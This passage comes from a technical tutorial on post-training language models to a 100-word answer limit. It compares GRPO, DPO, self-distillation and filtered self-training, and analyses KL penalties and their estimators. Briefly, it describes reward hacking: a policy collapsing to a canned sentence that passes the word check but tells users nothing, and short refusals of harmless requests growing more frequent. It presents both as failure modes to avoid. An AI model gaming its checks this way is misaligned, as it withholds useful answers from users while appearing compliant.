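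where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that two of the eight responses pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass has an advantage of $0.75/0.433=+1.73$ and each fail one of $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. If only one response passes, its advantage is +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so a rare success gets a stronger push.

If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight pass. Such a group contributes nothing to the update, although the developer has paid to generate it. For a prompt with pass rate $p$, the probability of this is $p^G+(1-p)^G$:

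| Pass rate on the prompt | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 16 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% |

These pass rates are for individual prompts. An assistant would also average 20% if it always answered the same fifth of its prompts briefly and the rest at length, but none of its groups would contain both outcomes. Of the 100 puzzles in Chaudhry's mixed set, 73 produced both right and wrong answers in eight tries. Removing the other 27 changed the GRPO-trained model's accuracy by only about a point, which is consistent with their having contributed very little.

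In the full objective, token $t$ of response $y_i$ contributes

$$m_{i,t}=\min\left(\hat{A}_i\,\rho_{i,t},\;\hat{A}_i\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\right)$$

GRPO averages these contributions over the $|y_i|$ tokens of each response and then over the $G$ responses in the group.

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy generated it. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, once a token in a passing response has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. This limits how far one batch can move the model. Many developers also subtract the KL penalty.

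Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so a false sentence in a 90-word answer gets the same +1.73 as the correct ones. Dividing by the response's length $|y_i|$ gives the longest failing responses the smallest penalty per token, which is a problem when training a word limit. With an advantage of −0.58, a failing response of 400 tokens gets about −0.0014 per token, whereas one of 150 tokens gets −0.0038. Chaudhry's runs avoid this by averaging over all the tokens in a batch together.

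Dividing by the standard deviation can also cause trouble when a grading model gives fractional scores. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which trains models on instructions with several constraints, warns that the calculation becomes fragile when the scores in a group are nearly alike. If seven responses score 0.70 and one scores 0.71, the higher-scoring response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had passed and the other seven had failed. But the 0.01 difference may only be noise in the grader.

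### Self-distillation

An aligned model can often produce short answers if the prompt asks for them. Self-distillation makes use of this by training the model to behave without the request as it does with it. One copy, the teacher, has extra information in its prompt. The other, the student, has only the user's question. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, call their version self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). Their teacher's prompt contains the question, a demonstration of a good response to it, and a request for a response of the model's own. For the 100-word assistant, the algorithm runs as follows:

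1. Obtain a demonstration for each prompt, here a complete and accurate answer of at most 100 words. A larger model can write these, and the scorer can reject any that are too long.
2. Give the student and the teacher the weights of the aligned model.
3. Sample one response from the student, which has only the question.
4. Run the teacher, with the demonstration in its prompt, over the student's response. At each position, record the probabilities that it gives to every possible next token.
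5. Update the student so that its own next-token probabilities move towards the teacher's.
6. Move the teacher's weights a small step towards the student's, then return to step 3 with new prompts.

The loss in step 5, in the form that Joshi and colleagues give, adds up a KL divergence at each token of the student's response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDFT}}=\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(T_t\,\|\,S_t\right)$$

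Here $T_t$ and $S_t$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the token at position $t$. Both depend on the question and what the student has written so far, and the teacher's also depend on the demonstration. Training minimises the average of this sum over the student's responses. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with the two distributions in the opposite order but found that the order used here worked better in practice.

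Suppose the student has written 95 words and reached the end of a sentence. It gives a probability of 0.1 to stopping there and 0.9 to continuing, while the teacher gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence at that token is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.1)+0.4\ln(0.4/0.9)=0.75$ nats, and the update makes the student more likely to stop. A word counter returns only one number for the whole response, which doesn't show where the response should have ended.

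The scorer screens the demonstrations and checks that the teacher shows the target behaviour, but its scores do not appear in this loss. The check matters because a teacher that kept to a 100-word limit only 60% of the time, for example, would be a poor guide for the student. On a test of choosing the right software tool for a request, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time unaided and 100% with a demonstration in its prompt.

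Context distillation, an older method, uses a fixed instruction such as "answer in at most 100 words" instead of demonstrations, and usually trains the student on text the teacher wrote. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training on their teacher's responses worked better than ordinary SFT but worse than SDFT. They tested SDFT on science questions, tool use, medicine and new facts, so its performance on a style rule is less certain.

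The gradual update in step 6 was important. Using the frozen aligned model as the teacher kept training stable but gave a worse final result, and using the current student as its own teacher made training diverge. SDFT took about four times as long as SFT and used 2.5 times as much computation. However, it needs only one response per prompt, while GRPO needs a group.

SDFT depends on how well the model can learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it scored below SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points above it at 7 billion and 7 points above it at 14 billion. Some students picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from their teachers, though the students' prompts contained no text to refer to. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly fixed this. Shenfeld and colleagues had more trouble with large changes in how a model writes, such as getting it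 to reason step by step when it had not done so before.

### Where the training responses come from

On-policy data are responses sampled from the current policy. GRPO and SDFT use them throughout training. Filtered self-training and DPO start with nearly on-policy data if the aligned model wrote the responses, but the data become less so as the policy changes.

| Method | Source of responses | On-policy? | What happens to failures |
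|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered self-training | Aligned model, sampled once | Only at the start | Discarded |
| Filtered self-training, repeated | Latest policy, once per round | Approximately | Discarded |
| DPO | Fixed set of pairs | At the start, if the aligned model wrote them | Become less probable relative to passes |
| GRPO | Current policy, every step | Yes | Become less probable |
| SDFT | Current policy, every step | Yes | Teacher corrects them token by token |

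Fresh samples show what the policy still gets wrong. Once the assistant passes 80% of the time, most of its failures may be answers of 105 or 110 words. The original samples, many of them 200 words long, contain few examples of that mistake. Training on fresh, or on-policy, samples may also reduce the loss of other abilities, although researchers disagree about how much.

Chaudhry compared GRPO with filtered self-training on the small model Qwen3-4B-Base, using the same puzzles and checker for both. To be fair to filtered self-training, he tried nine combinations of settings for it on each set of puzzles and only one for GRPO. The starting model solved 67.3% of the test puzzles.

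| Training puzzles | Filtered self-training | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| The 73 mixed puzzles with both outcomes | 66.9% | 77.8% |

A single round of filtered self-training barely changed these results, which come from always choosing the most probable next token, but it raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54% when the model sampled its answers at random. That gain may come mostly from learning the answer format, because GRPO with a reward for stating a final answer, right or wrong, raised the same measure to 60.3%.

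Filtered self-training improved from 66.9% to 70.1% on the 73 puzzles when each of its three rounds sampled new responses from the latest model. This closed about 30% of the gap with GRPO. The rest of the gap could come from GRPO's use of failures or from its more frequent sampling, 300 times instead of three. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, and it covers only one kind of puzzle.

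*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on IFEval's checkable instructions with GRPO and with REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method that multiplies each update by the raw reward. When the reward is 1 or 0, failures contribute nothing to the REINFORCE update, which makes it much like filtered self-training on fresh samples. The table gives the gains in percentage points for both methods and for SFT on responses from a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, after the checker had removed the failures.

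| Starting model | REINFORCE | GRPO | SFT on the larger model's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.8 | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.7 | 17.0 | 24.2 |

Comparing responses within a group made a large difference for Qwen and almost none for Llama. On this task, training on good responses from a stronger model produced the biggest gains, but it also weakened the models' other abilities more. For a developer with access to such a model, reinforcement learning may not produce the highest pass rate.

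### The IF-RLVR recipe

Pyatkin and colleagues applied GRPO to a wide range of checkable instructions, a method they call IF-RLVR (instruction following with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards). They took requests from an open SFT dataset and added one to six constraints to each, drawn from IFEval and their own training constraints. They used a list of conflicting constraints to avoid impossible combinations. Most runs used 60,000 to 100,000 of these prompts, with 16 responses per prompt. Training for 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

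Three of their starting models had already been through instruction tuning, so they resemble the aligned model in the adaptation task:

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT and DPO) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The gains on IFBench are more impressive because none of its constraints appeared in training. Models that started without instruction tuning did even better on it, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.1. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning these models wrote before answering.

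On IFEval's length constraints, the closest match to the 100-word limit, Tülu's score rose from 68.6 to 89.3. Other experiments in the same work suggest how to train for such a limit:

- Leaving length or keyword constraints out of training reduced the IFEval score most, while leaving out constraints on letter case or format hardly mattered. Control over length evidently doesn't come free with training on other constraints.
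- Training on one range of numbers and testing on another gave worse results. For example, the models might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and face limits of 1 to 20 in the test. A wider range that included the test values worked as well as the test range itself, and often better.
- Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training with up to three, even though the test prompts had no more than three.

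*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the recipe on 95,373 of the released prompts, using Tülu 3 8B and two smaller Qwen3 models. Each Qwen3 model was trained with and without reasoning. The average share of IFBench prompts whose constraints the model met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, close to the original gains, but the answers got worse.

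Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO on the same 31,751 prompts, with the same checking code:

| Starting model | Test | Before | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT only | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT only | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT and DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT and DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

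GRPO scored higher than DPO in every comparison, and DPO slightly lowered one IFEval score. But the final gap of 1.3 points on IFBench is only about four of the 300 prompts. The comparison also doesn't isolate the algorithm, because GRPO trained on the model's own responses, while the DPO pairs came from five other models. Those models met every constraint on only 6% to 26% of the prompts, mostly the easy ones. Of their fully correct responses, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and 2% were to prompts with five.

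*Aletheia* (2026) found a smaller gap between DPO and GRPO when training models to check computer code, and DPO rivalled GRPO at the larger model sizes. It built its DPO pairs from 100 samples per prompt, chosen so that the failures would resemble those found in on-policy sampling. Much of DPO's disadvantage in the instruction-following experiment may therefore come from the source of its pairs.

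### When almost no response passes

At a pass rate near zero, filtered self-training has no data, DPO has no passing response to put in a pair, and nearly every GRPO group of eight contains only failures. The first step is to check whether the model ever produces a passing response. A prompt with a 5% pass rate has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 samples, and one with a 1% pass rate has a 47% chance.

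Peng and colleagues ran this test on IFEval with two models whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. Counting a prompt as solved if any of 64 responses passed raised the score by more than 20 points over a single try, so the models already produced correct responses that reinforcement learning could reinforce. In Chaudhry's experiment, the starting model solved 98% of a sample of 100 puzzles within 64 tries. GRPO made the model solve on the first attempt puzzles it had previously solved only occasionally, but it did not increase the share solved within 64 tries.

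#### Easier prompts

The developer of the 100-word assistant could begin with questions that have short answers, or with a limit of 200 words, and make the task harder as the pass rate rises. Some of the improvement should carry over to harder prompts. When Chaudhry trained with GRPO only on easy puzzles, accuracy on hard ones rose from 29.0% to 40.7%. Training on the mixed set raised it to 58.0%, so the developer should add harder prompts as soon as some of their responses pass.

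*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that the wording of the prompt also matters: it determined whether GRPO had any signal to learn from when training a model of about a billion parameters on school mathematics. The developer could add "Answer in at most 100 words" to the prompts when sampling. With filtered self-training, the developer can easily delete that sentence before SFT, so that the model learns to be brief without being asked. With GRPO, deleting it would mean training on responses to a different prompt, which are no longer on-policy. It would be safer to start training with the sentence in place and remove it from a growing share of the prompts.

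#### Partial credit

A score with intermediate values can rank responses that all fail. Suppose the reward is 1 up to 100 words and falls steadily to 0 at 200. Four responses of 130, 150, 170 and 190 words would all fail the original check, so the model would learn nothing from them. With this reward they score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The model therefore learns to write shorter answers before any of them are within the limit.

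Rewarding a response for the share of checks it passes can help a model learn to meet several constraints, but it can also leave one of them unmet. Yamashita and colleagues tested this with a small program-writing policy that had to produce a program giving the right output for 60 different inputs. With a reward only for passing all 60 checks, GRPO never reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program, even after 512,000 samples. With a reward for the share passed, it reached that level in seven of 15 runs. In one version of the task, programs passed 98% of the checks on average but had only a 0.03% chance of being right on one particular input, and fixing that input would have raised the reward only slightly.

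Their alternative ranks one response above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. Suppose the assistant must stay within 100 words, include a title and avoid commas. A short response with a title and commas ranks above a short response with commas but no title. Neither can be ranked against a long response without commas, which fails the length check but passes the comma check that they fail. The policy is then trained on the remaining comparisons with an extension of the DPO loss. This version reached the 90% mark in all 15 runs, after about 100,000 samples or slightly fewer. The program-writing policy was very small, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to a language model.

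#### Demonstrations

If the policy never produces the behaviour, the developer can supply examples. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares SFT with GRPO on the hard tasks of a benchmark, starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One pass of SFT over correct answers raised the average reward from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO raised it to 0.314. The paper acknowledges that 15 steps are far too few for a fair test of GRPO, but the result shows how quickly demonstrations can work.

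These methods can also work when the model starts with no correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters that had happened after its training. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 80% with SFT on questions and answers about the events, and to 89% with SDFT. To reach 89%, the teacher needed both the source article and the answer in its prompt. With the article alone, SDFT reached only 75%.

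Demonstrations don't require new human preference annotations. For their science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues sampled up to eight responses from GPT-4o and kept one whose final answer was correct, giving them a demonstration for every training question. They also suggest following SDFT with reinforcement learning. If demonstrations raised the 100-word assistant's pass rate from almost zero to 20% on each prompt, about five in six GRPO groups of eight responses would contain both a pass and a failure.

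## What does the frozen reference model do?

GRPO and similar methods use the reference model to compute the KL penalty during training. The reference model computes a probability for every token in each response the policy has generated, and the penalty is based on comparing these probabilities with the policy's. The reference model doesn't generate any text itself during training.

### The best policy under the penalty

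For a single prompt, the objective is the average of $r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's responses. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, give the distribution that maximises it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

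The exponential multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its score, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the resulting probabilities sum to 1.

To see why this is the maximum, rearrange the formula to give the score:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

Putting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves an expression that Chen and colleagues also use:

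$$J(\pi_\theta)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*\right)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

With a pass-or-fail scorer, the multiplier is $e^{1/\beta}$ for a pass and 1 for a failure. If the reference model passes with probability $p$, the optimal pass rate is

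$$q=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

For the 100-word assistant, $p$ is 0.2:

| β | Multiplier for a pass | Optimal pass rate | KL divergence (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% | 0.11 | 0.295 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% | 0.47 | 0.412 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 97% | 1.45 | 0.683 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 1.61 | 0.839 |

Reducing β further hardly changes the optimal policy. The policy multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. When it produces only passing responses, each is $1/p$ times as probable as under the reference model, and the divergence from that model is $\ln(1/p)$. For the assistant this is 1.61 nats, and the optimal policy's divergence never exceeds it, however small β is. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the distribution that filtered self-training aims for.

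Keeping relative probabilities protects the assistant against some failures but not others. If the reference model gives an empty response once in 10,000 samples, the fully compliant optimum gives one once in 2,000, which is still rare. But if the reference model refuses 2% of harmless requests, always in one line, those refusals pass the word check and rise to 10% at the optimum. The penalty can't prevent this, because every short response becomes five times as likely.

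The starting pass rate matters more when the behaviour is rare. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the penalty raises a prompt's pass rate from 1% to over 99%, but from one in 10,000 to only 69%, and from one in a million to only 2%. If the aligned model produces the target behaviour less often than roughly $e^{-1/\beta}$, here one in 22,000, the best policy still produces it less than half the time.

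DPO's internal score also comes from the rearranged formula. Since a pass scores 1 more than a failure, their log-ratios should differ by $1/\beta$ at the optimum, or 10 nats when β is 0.1. On pairs that a scorer labels the same way every time, DPO's loss keeps falling beyond that point, so long training can take the policy past the optimum.

### Where real training departs from the optimum

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. As Liu and colleagues explain, developers instead adjust the model's parameters to approximate $\pi^*$. Training takes small steps based on a few samples and can stop at a policy that is quite different from $\pi^*$ but achieves nearly the same objective value.

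For example, suppose the policy learns to answer every prompt with the same canned 20-token sentence, which passes the word check but tells the user nothing. If the reference model gives each token a probability of 5%, the sentence has a log-probability of about −60, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is about 60 nats. The table compares this policy with the untrained model and the optimum.

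| Policy | Objective at β = 0.001 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Always the canned sentence | 0.940 | −5.0 |
| Optimum | 0.998 | 0.839 |

At β = 0.001, the penalty lowers the canned sentence's reward by only 0.06. Moving from the untrained model to the canned sentence gains 0.74, and moving from there to useful short answers would gain less than 0.06 more. A policy that has reached the canned sentence also samples nothing else, so training has no better response to reinforce. With no penalty, the canned policy's score equals that of the best possible policy, and it falls below the untrained model's only if β is above about 0.013.

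A large β can keep the policy from learning the behaviour at all, so, as Liu and colleagues note, developers usually train several models with different values of β to find one that works.

Another difference is that the penalty covers only the prompts in the training collection. If that collection has no requests for dangerous information, a policy that starts answering them incurs no penalty.

The same β can also give penalties of different sizes in different programs. The KL divergence in the objective is a sum over the tokens of a response (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*). When the assistant complies fully, this sum is 1.61 nats, which averages 0.012 nats per token over a 130-token response. A program that subtracts β times the per-token average from the response's score therefore applies a penalty 1/130 as large as one that subtracts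 β times the sum.

GRPO averages over tokens too. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that averages the advantage along with the penalty, so the balance between them within a response stays the same. However, GRPO divides the scores by the group's standard deviation, but not the penalty. When two of eight responses pass, dividing by 0.433 has the same effect as reducing β from 0.1 to 0.043. A coefficient copied from another project is therefore only a starting point for tuning.

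### The two directions of KL divergence

The objective uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the policy's responses. It penalises the policy heavily for giving responses that the reference model almost never gives, but only mildly for no longer giving responses that the reference model often gives. The opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, averages over the reference model's responses, so it penalises the policy for no longer giving any one of them.

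This difference matters when training is meant to remove a behaviour. Here, the assistant is supposed to stop giving long answers, which make up 80% of the reference model's responses. As the assistant's pass rate approaches 100%, the divergence used in the objective levels off at 1.61 nats, while the divergence in the opposite direction grows without limit. At a pass rate of 99.9%, the values are 1.60 and 5.03 nats respectively.

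Tang and Munos give the best policy under a penalty in the opposite direction:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda-r(x,y)}$$

Here λ is the number larger than the highest score that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the assistant at β = 0.1, λ is 1.0217, and the pass rate is $0.1\times0.2/0.0217$, or 92%. The next table compares the two penalties at other coefficients.

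| β | Optimal pass rate, penalty on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Optimal pass rate, penalty on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 85% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 99% |

When the coefficient β is small, a penalty in the opposite direction leaves a fraction of roughly 0.8β of the answers long. A developer whose pass rate stalls at 92% might blame the scorer or the learning rate when the cause is the direction of the penalty.

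Most researchers call the divergence in the objective "reverse KL" and the one with the distributions swapped "forward KL", but Tang and Munos use "reverse" for $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. Checking the order of the two distributions is safer than relying on the name.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

An exact calculation of either divergence would need the probability of every possible response, so training programs estimate it from the responses they have sampled. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes three estimators, which he calls $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$. With $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for a response $y$ sampled from the policy, they are

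$$k_1=-\ln u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\ln u$$

The first estimator is the log-ratio inside the definition of the divergence, so its expected value is correct. But it is negative whenever the policy makes a response less probable than the reference model does. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that even an average over many samples can be negative, although the true divergence never is.

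The estimator $k_3$ adds $u-1$ to $k_1$. This does not change the mean, because $u$ averages 1 over the policy's responses. It makes every individual value zero or positive, because $\ln u$ is never greater than $u-1$, and this reduces the noise. The estimator $k_2$ is also never negative, but its average is slightly wrong.

If the reference model answers a prompt within the limit 25% of the time and the policy does so 50% of the time, the true divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.25)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.75)=0.144$ nats.

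| Estimator | Value for a short answer | Value for a long answer | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| $k_2$ | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| $k_3$ | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate was 20 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. With a true divergence of 0.5, the ratios were 2 for $k_1$, 1.73 for $k_2$ and 1.7 for $k_3$, and the average of $k_2$ was 25% off. Based on these results, $k_3$ is the best of the three for measuring how far a policy has moved.

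The average of the k3 KL estimate is correct only for responses from the current policy. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that the average over tokens from any other source estimates neither direction of the divergence.

### Why a good estimate can give the wrong gradient

Training requires the gradient of the divergence, which gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. GRPO estimates this gradient by differentiating $k_3$ as a loss. Although $k_3$ equals the divergence on average, differentiating it gives the gradient of the opposite divergence, with the two models swapped.

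The policy affects the average of an estimator $k$ in two ways, by changing the value of $k$ for each response and by changing how often each response occurs. The full gradient includes both:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta]$$

Software that differentiates the loss takes the sampled responses as given, so it computes only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]$. For $k_3$ this comes to

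$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla k_3]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[(1-u)\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta\right]=-\sum_y\pi_\theta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$$

The 1 drops out because the policy's probabilities add up to 1, which makes the average of $\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$ zero. The remaining term is the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, because that divergence depends on the policy only through $-\sum\pi_{\text{ref}}\ln\pi_\theta$.

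The same steps give an average gradient of zero for $k_1$, so differentiating it adds noise but no penalty. For $k_2$ they give $\mathbb{E}[-\ln u\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta]$, which is the gradient the developer wanted, even though the average of $k_2$ itself is wrong.

Tang and Munos derived these results in 2025, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same conclusions for all three estimators. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also finds that the gradient of $k_3$ is biased and the gradient of $k_2$ is correct. It proposes a loss with the value of $k_3$ and the gradient of $k_2$.

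A developer can also subtract an estimate from the response's score as a plain number, so that the reinforcement learning algorithm treats it as part of the reward. This supplies only the other part of the full gradient, $\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta]$. That works for $k_1$, because the missing part is zero, but for $k_3$ most of the gradient is missing.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested these choices, except $k_2$, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. The table shows their results beside the gradients for the prompt with pass rates of 25% and 50%. Each gradient is the rate at which the penalty rises with the log-odds of a short answer. The correct gradient is 0.275, and the gradient for the opposite divergence is 0.250.

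| Estimator and use | Average gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$, subtracted from the score | 0.275 | Stable |
| $k_1$, differentiated as a loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| $k_3$, subtracted from the score | 0.025 | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$, differentiated as a loss | 0.250 | Stable |
| $k_2$, differentiated as a loss | 0.275 | Not tested |

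Of the two stable choices, using $k_1$ in the score gave better models than using $k_3$ as a loss. At β = 0.05, it made Qwen more accurate by an average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions, in relative terms. With Llama, the differences were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. These experiments rewarded correct final answers, so it is unclear whether training for a word limit would show a similar difference.

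Tang and Munos found no such advantage when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β at 0.001. The $k_3$ loss and the correct gradient produced much the same reward for a given divergence. They attribute this to the policy staying close to the reference model, where the two directions nearly agree. The gradients of 0.275 and 0.250 in the table are an example. But when the policy's pass rate is 99% and the reference model's is 20%, the correct gradient is 0.06 and the one from $k_3$ averages 0.79. Nearly all of the latter comes from the one response in 100 that is still long, and a small batch may not include such a response.

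Tang and Munos studied models that start far apart by training an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the $k_3$ loss made little progress. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which trains models that do not generate text one token at a time, only $k_2$ gave stable learning. The $k_3$ loss may therefore be a tolerable approximation for small changes to an ordinary language model, but a worse one as the policy moves further from the reference.

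In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) say that developers rarely use a penalty on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ at scale because it is unstable. Yet every project that uses GRPO's standard loss follows the gradient of that divergence at each token. Tang and Munos regard this as a bug because nobody deliberately chose the direction of the divergence.

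#### Whole responses and delayed samples

These results are exact when the response is a single choice. In a real response, each token affects the ones that follow. If the assistant opens with "Here is a detailed overview", most of what follows will be typical of a long answer. A loss that adds up separate token penalties does not penalise the opening words for this effect. Tang and Munos correct this omission by giving each token the sum of the log-ratios from its position to the end of the response. In their 70-billion-parameter experiment, gradients for the whole response reduced the divergence faster than any token-by-token loss.

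A further error appears when the responses come from an older version of the policy, as happens when the developer makes several updates from one batch. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO's probability ratio, $\rho_{i,t}$, multiplies the advantage but not the penalty. Multiplying $k_3$ by the ratio and differentiating the product fixes the token-level gradient. The correction helps even on the first update, when the ratio equals 1, because the ratio's gradient supplies the missing $k\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$ term.

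The penalty can also stabilize training on delayed samples. Large projects often save time by generating responses on separate machines while the policy is still changing, but this leaves the samples several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on number puzzles this way, with β = 0.005. Training became unstable without a penalty but remained stable with $k_1$ in the score or $k_3$ in the loss.

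### Which model to freeze

If every response to a prompt gets the same score, the multiplier is the same for all of them, and the optimal policy is the reference model itself. The choice of reference therefore determines how the policy should behave wherever responses get the same score.

Suppose a user asks for dangerous information, and every likely response is under 100 words, so they all pass the word counter. If the frozen reference is the aligned model and it refuses 99% of the time, the penalty pulls the policy towards that rate. If the reference is an earlier checkpoint that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning, and it refuses 60% of the time, the penalty pulls the policy towards 60%. OpenAI could use such a checkpoint for InstructGPT because the model had not yet been preference-tuned. For a model that has already been preference-tuned, the natural choice is the aligned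 model just before the adaptation.

The reference model also has to be capable of the new behaviour. Cha and Cho examine cases where it is not, using distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. Distillation tends to preserve common responses and lose rare ones. If the desired response is lost, on-policy training seldom samples it, and when it does, the penalty can outweigh the reward. When the reference model gives a response a probability of one in a million and the policy produces it half the time, the penalty on each such sample is β times 13 nats. At β = 0.1 that is 1.3, more than the entire reward for passing.

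They tested the idea on a toy distribution with eight clusters. The larger model covered six of them, while the distilled one covered only three or four and produced far fewer samples in the high-reward region. In experiments with small language models from the SmolLM2 family, those distilled before preference tuning ended with much lower rewards than those distilled afterwards. If the small version of the assistant seldom gives a complete short answer, a developer who also has a large version should therefore probably teach the word limit to the large one and then distil it.

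Cha and Cho make a similar claim about DPO, that its gradient vanishes when the reference model rarely gives the better response. This is wrong at the start of training if the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, because both responses then have an internal score of 0 and the gradient has its normal strength however rare the better response is.

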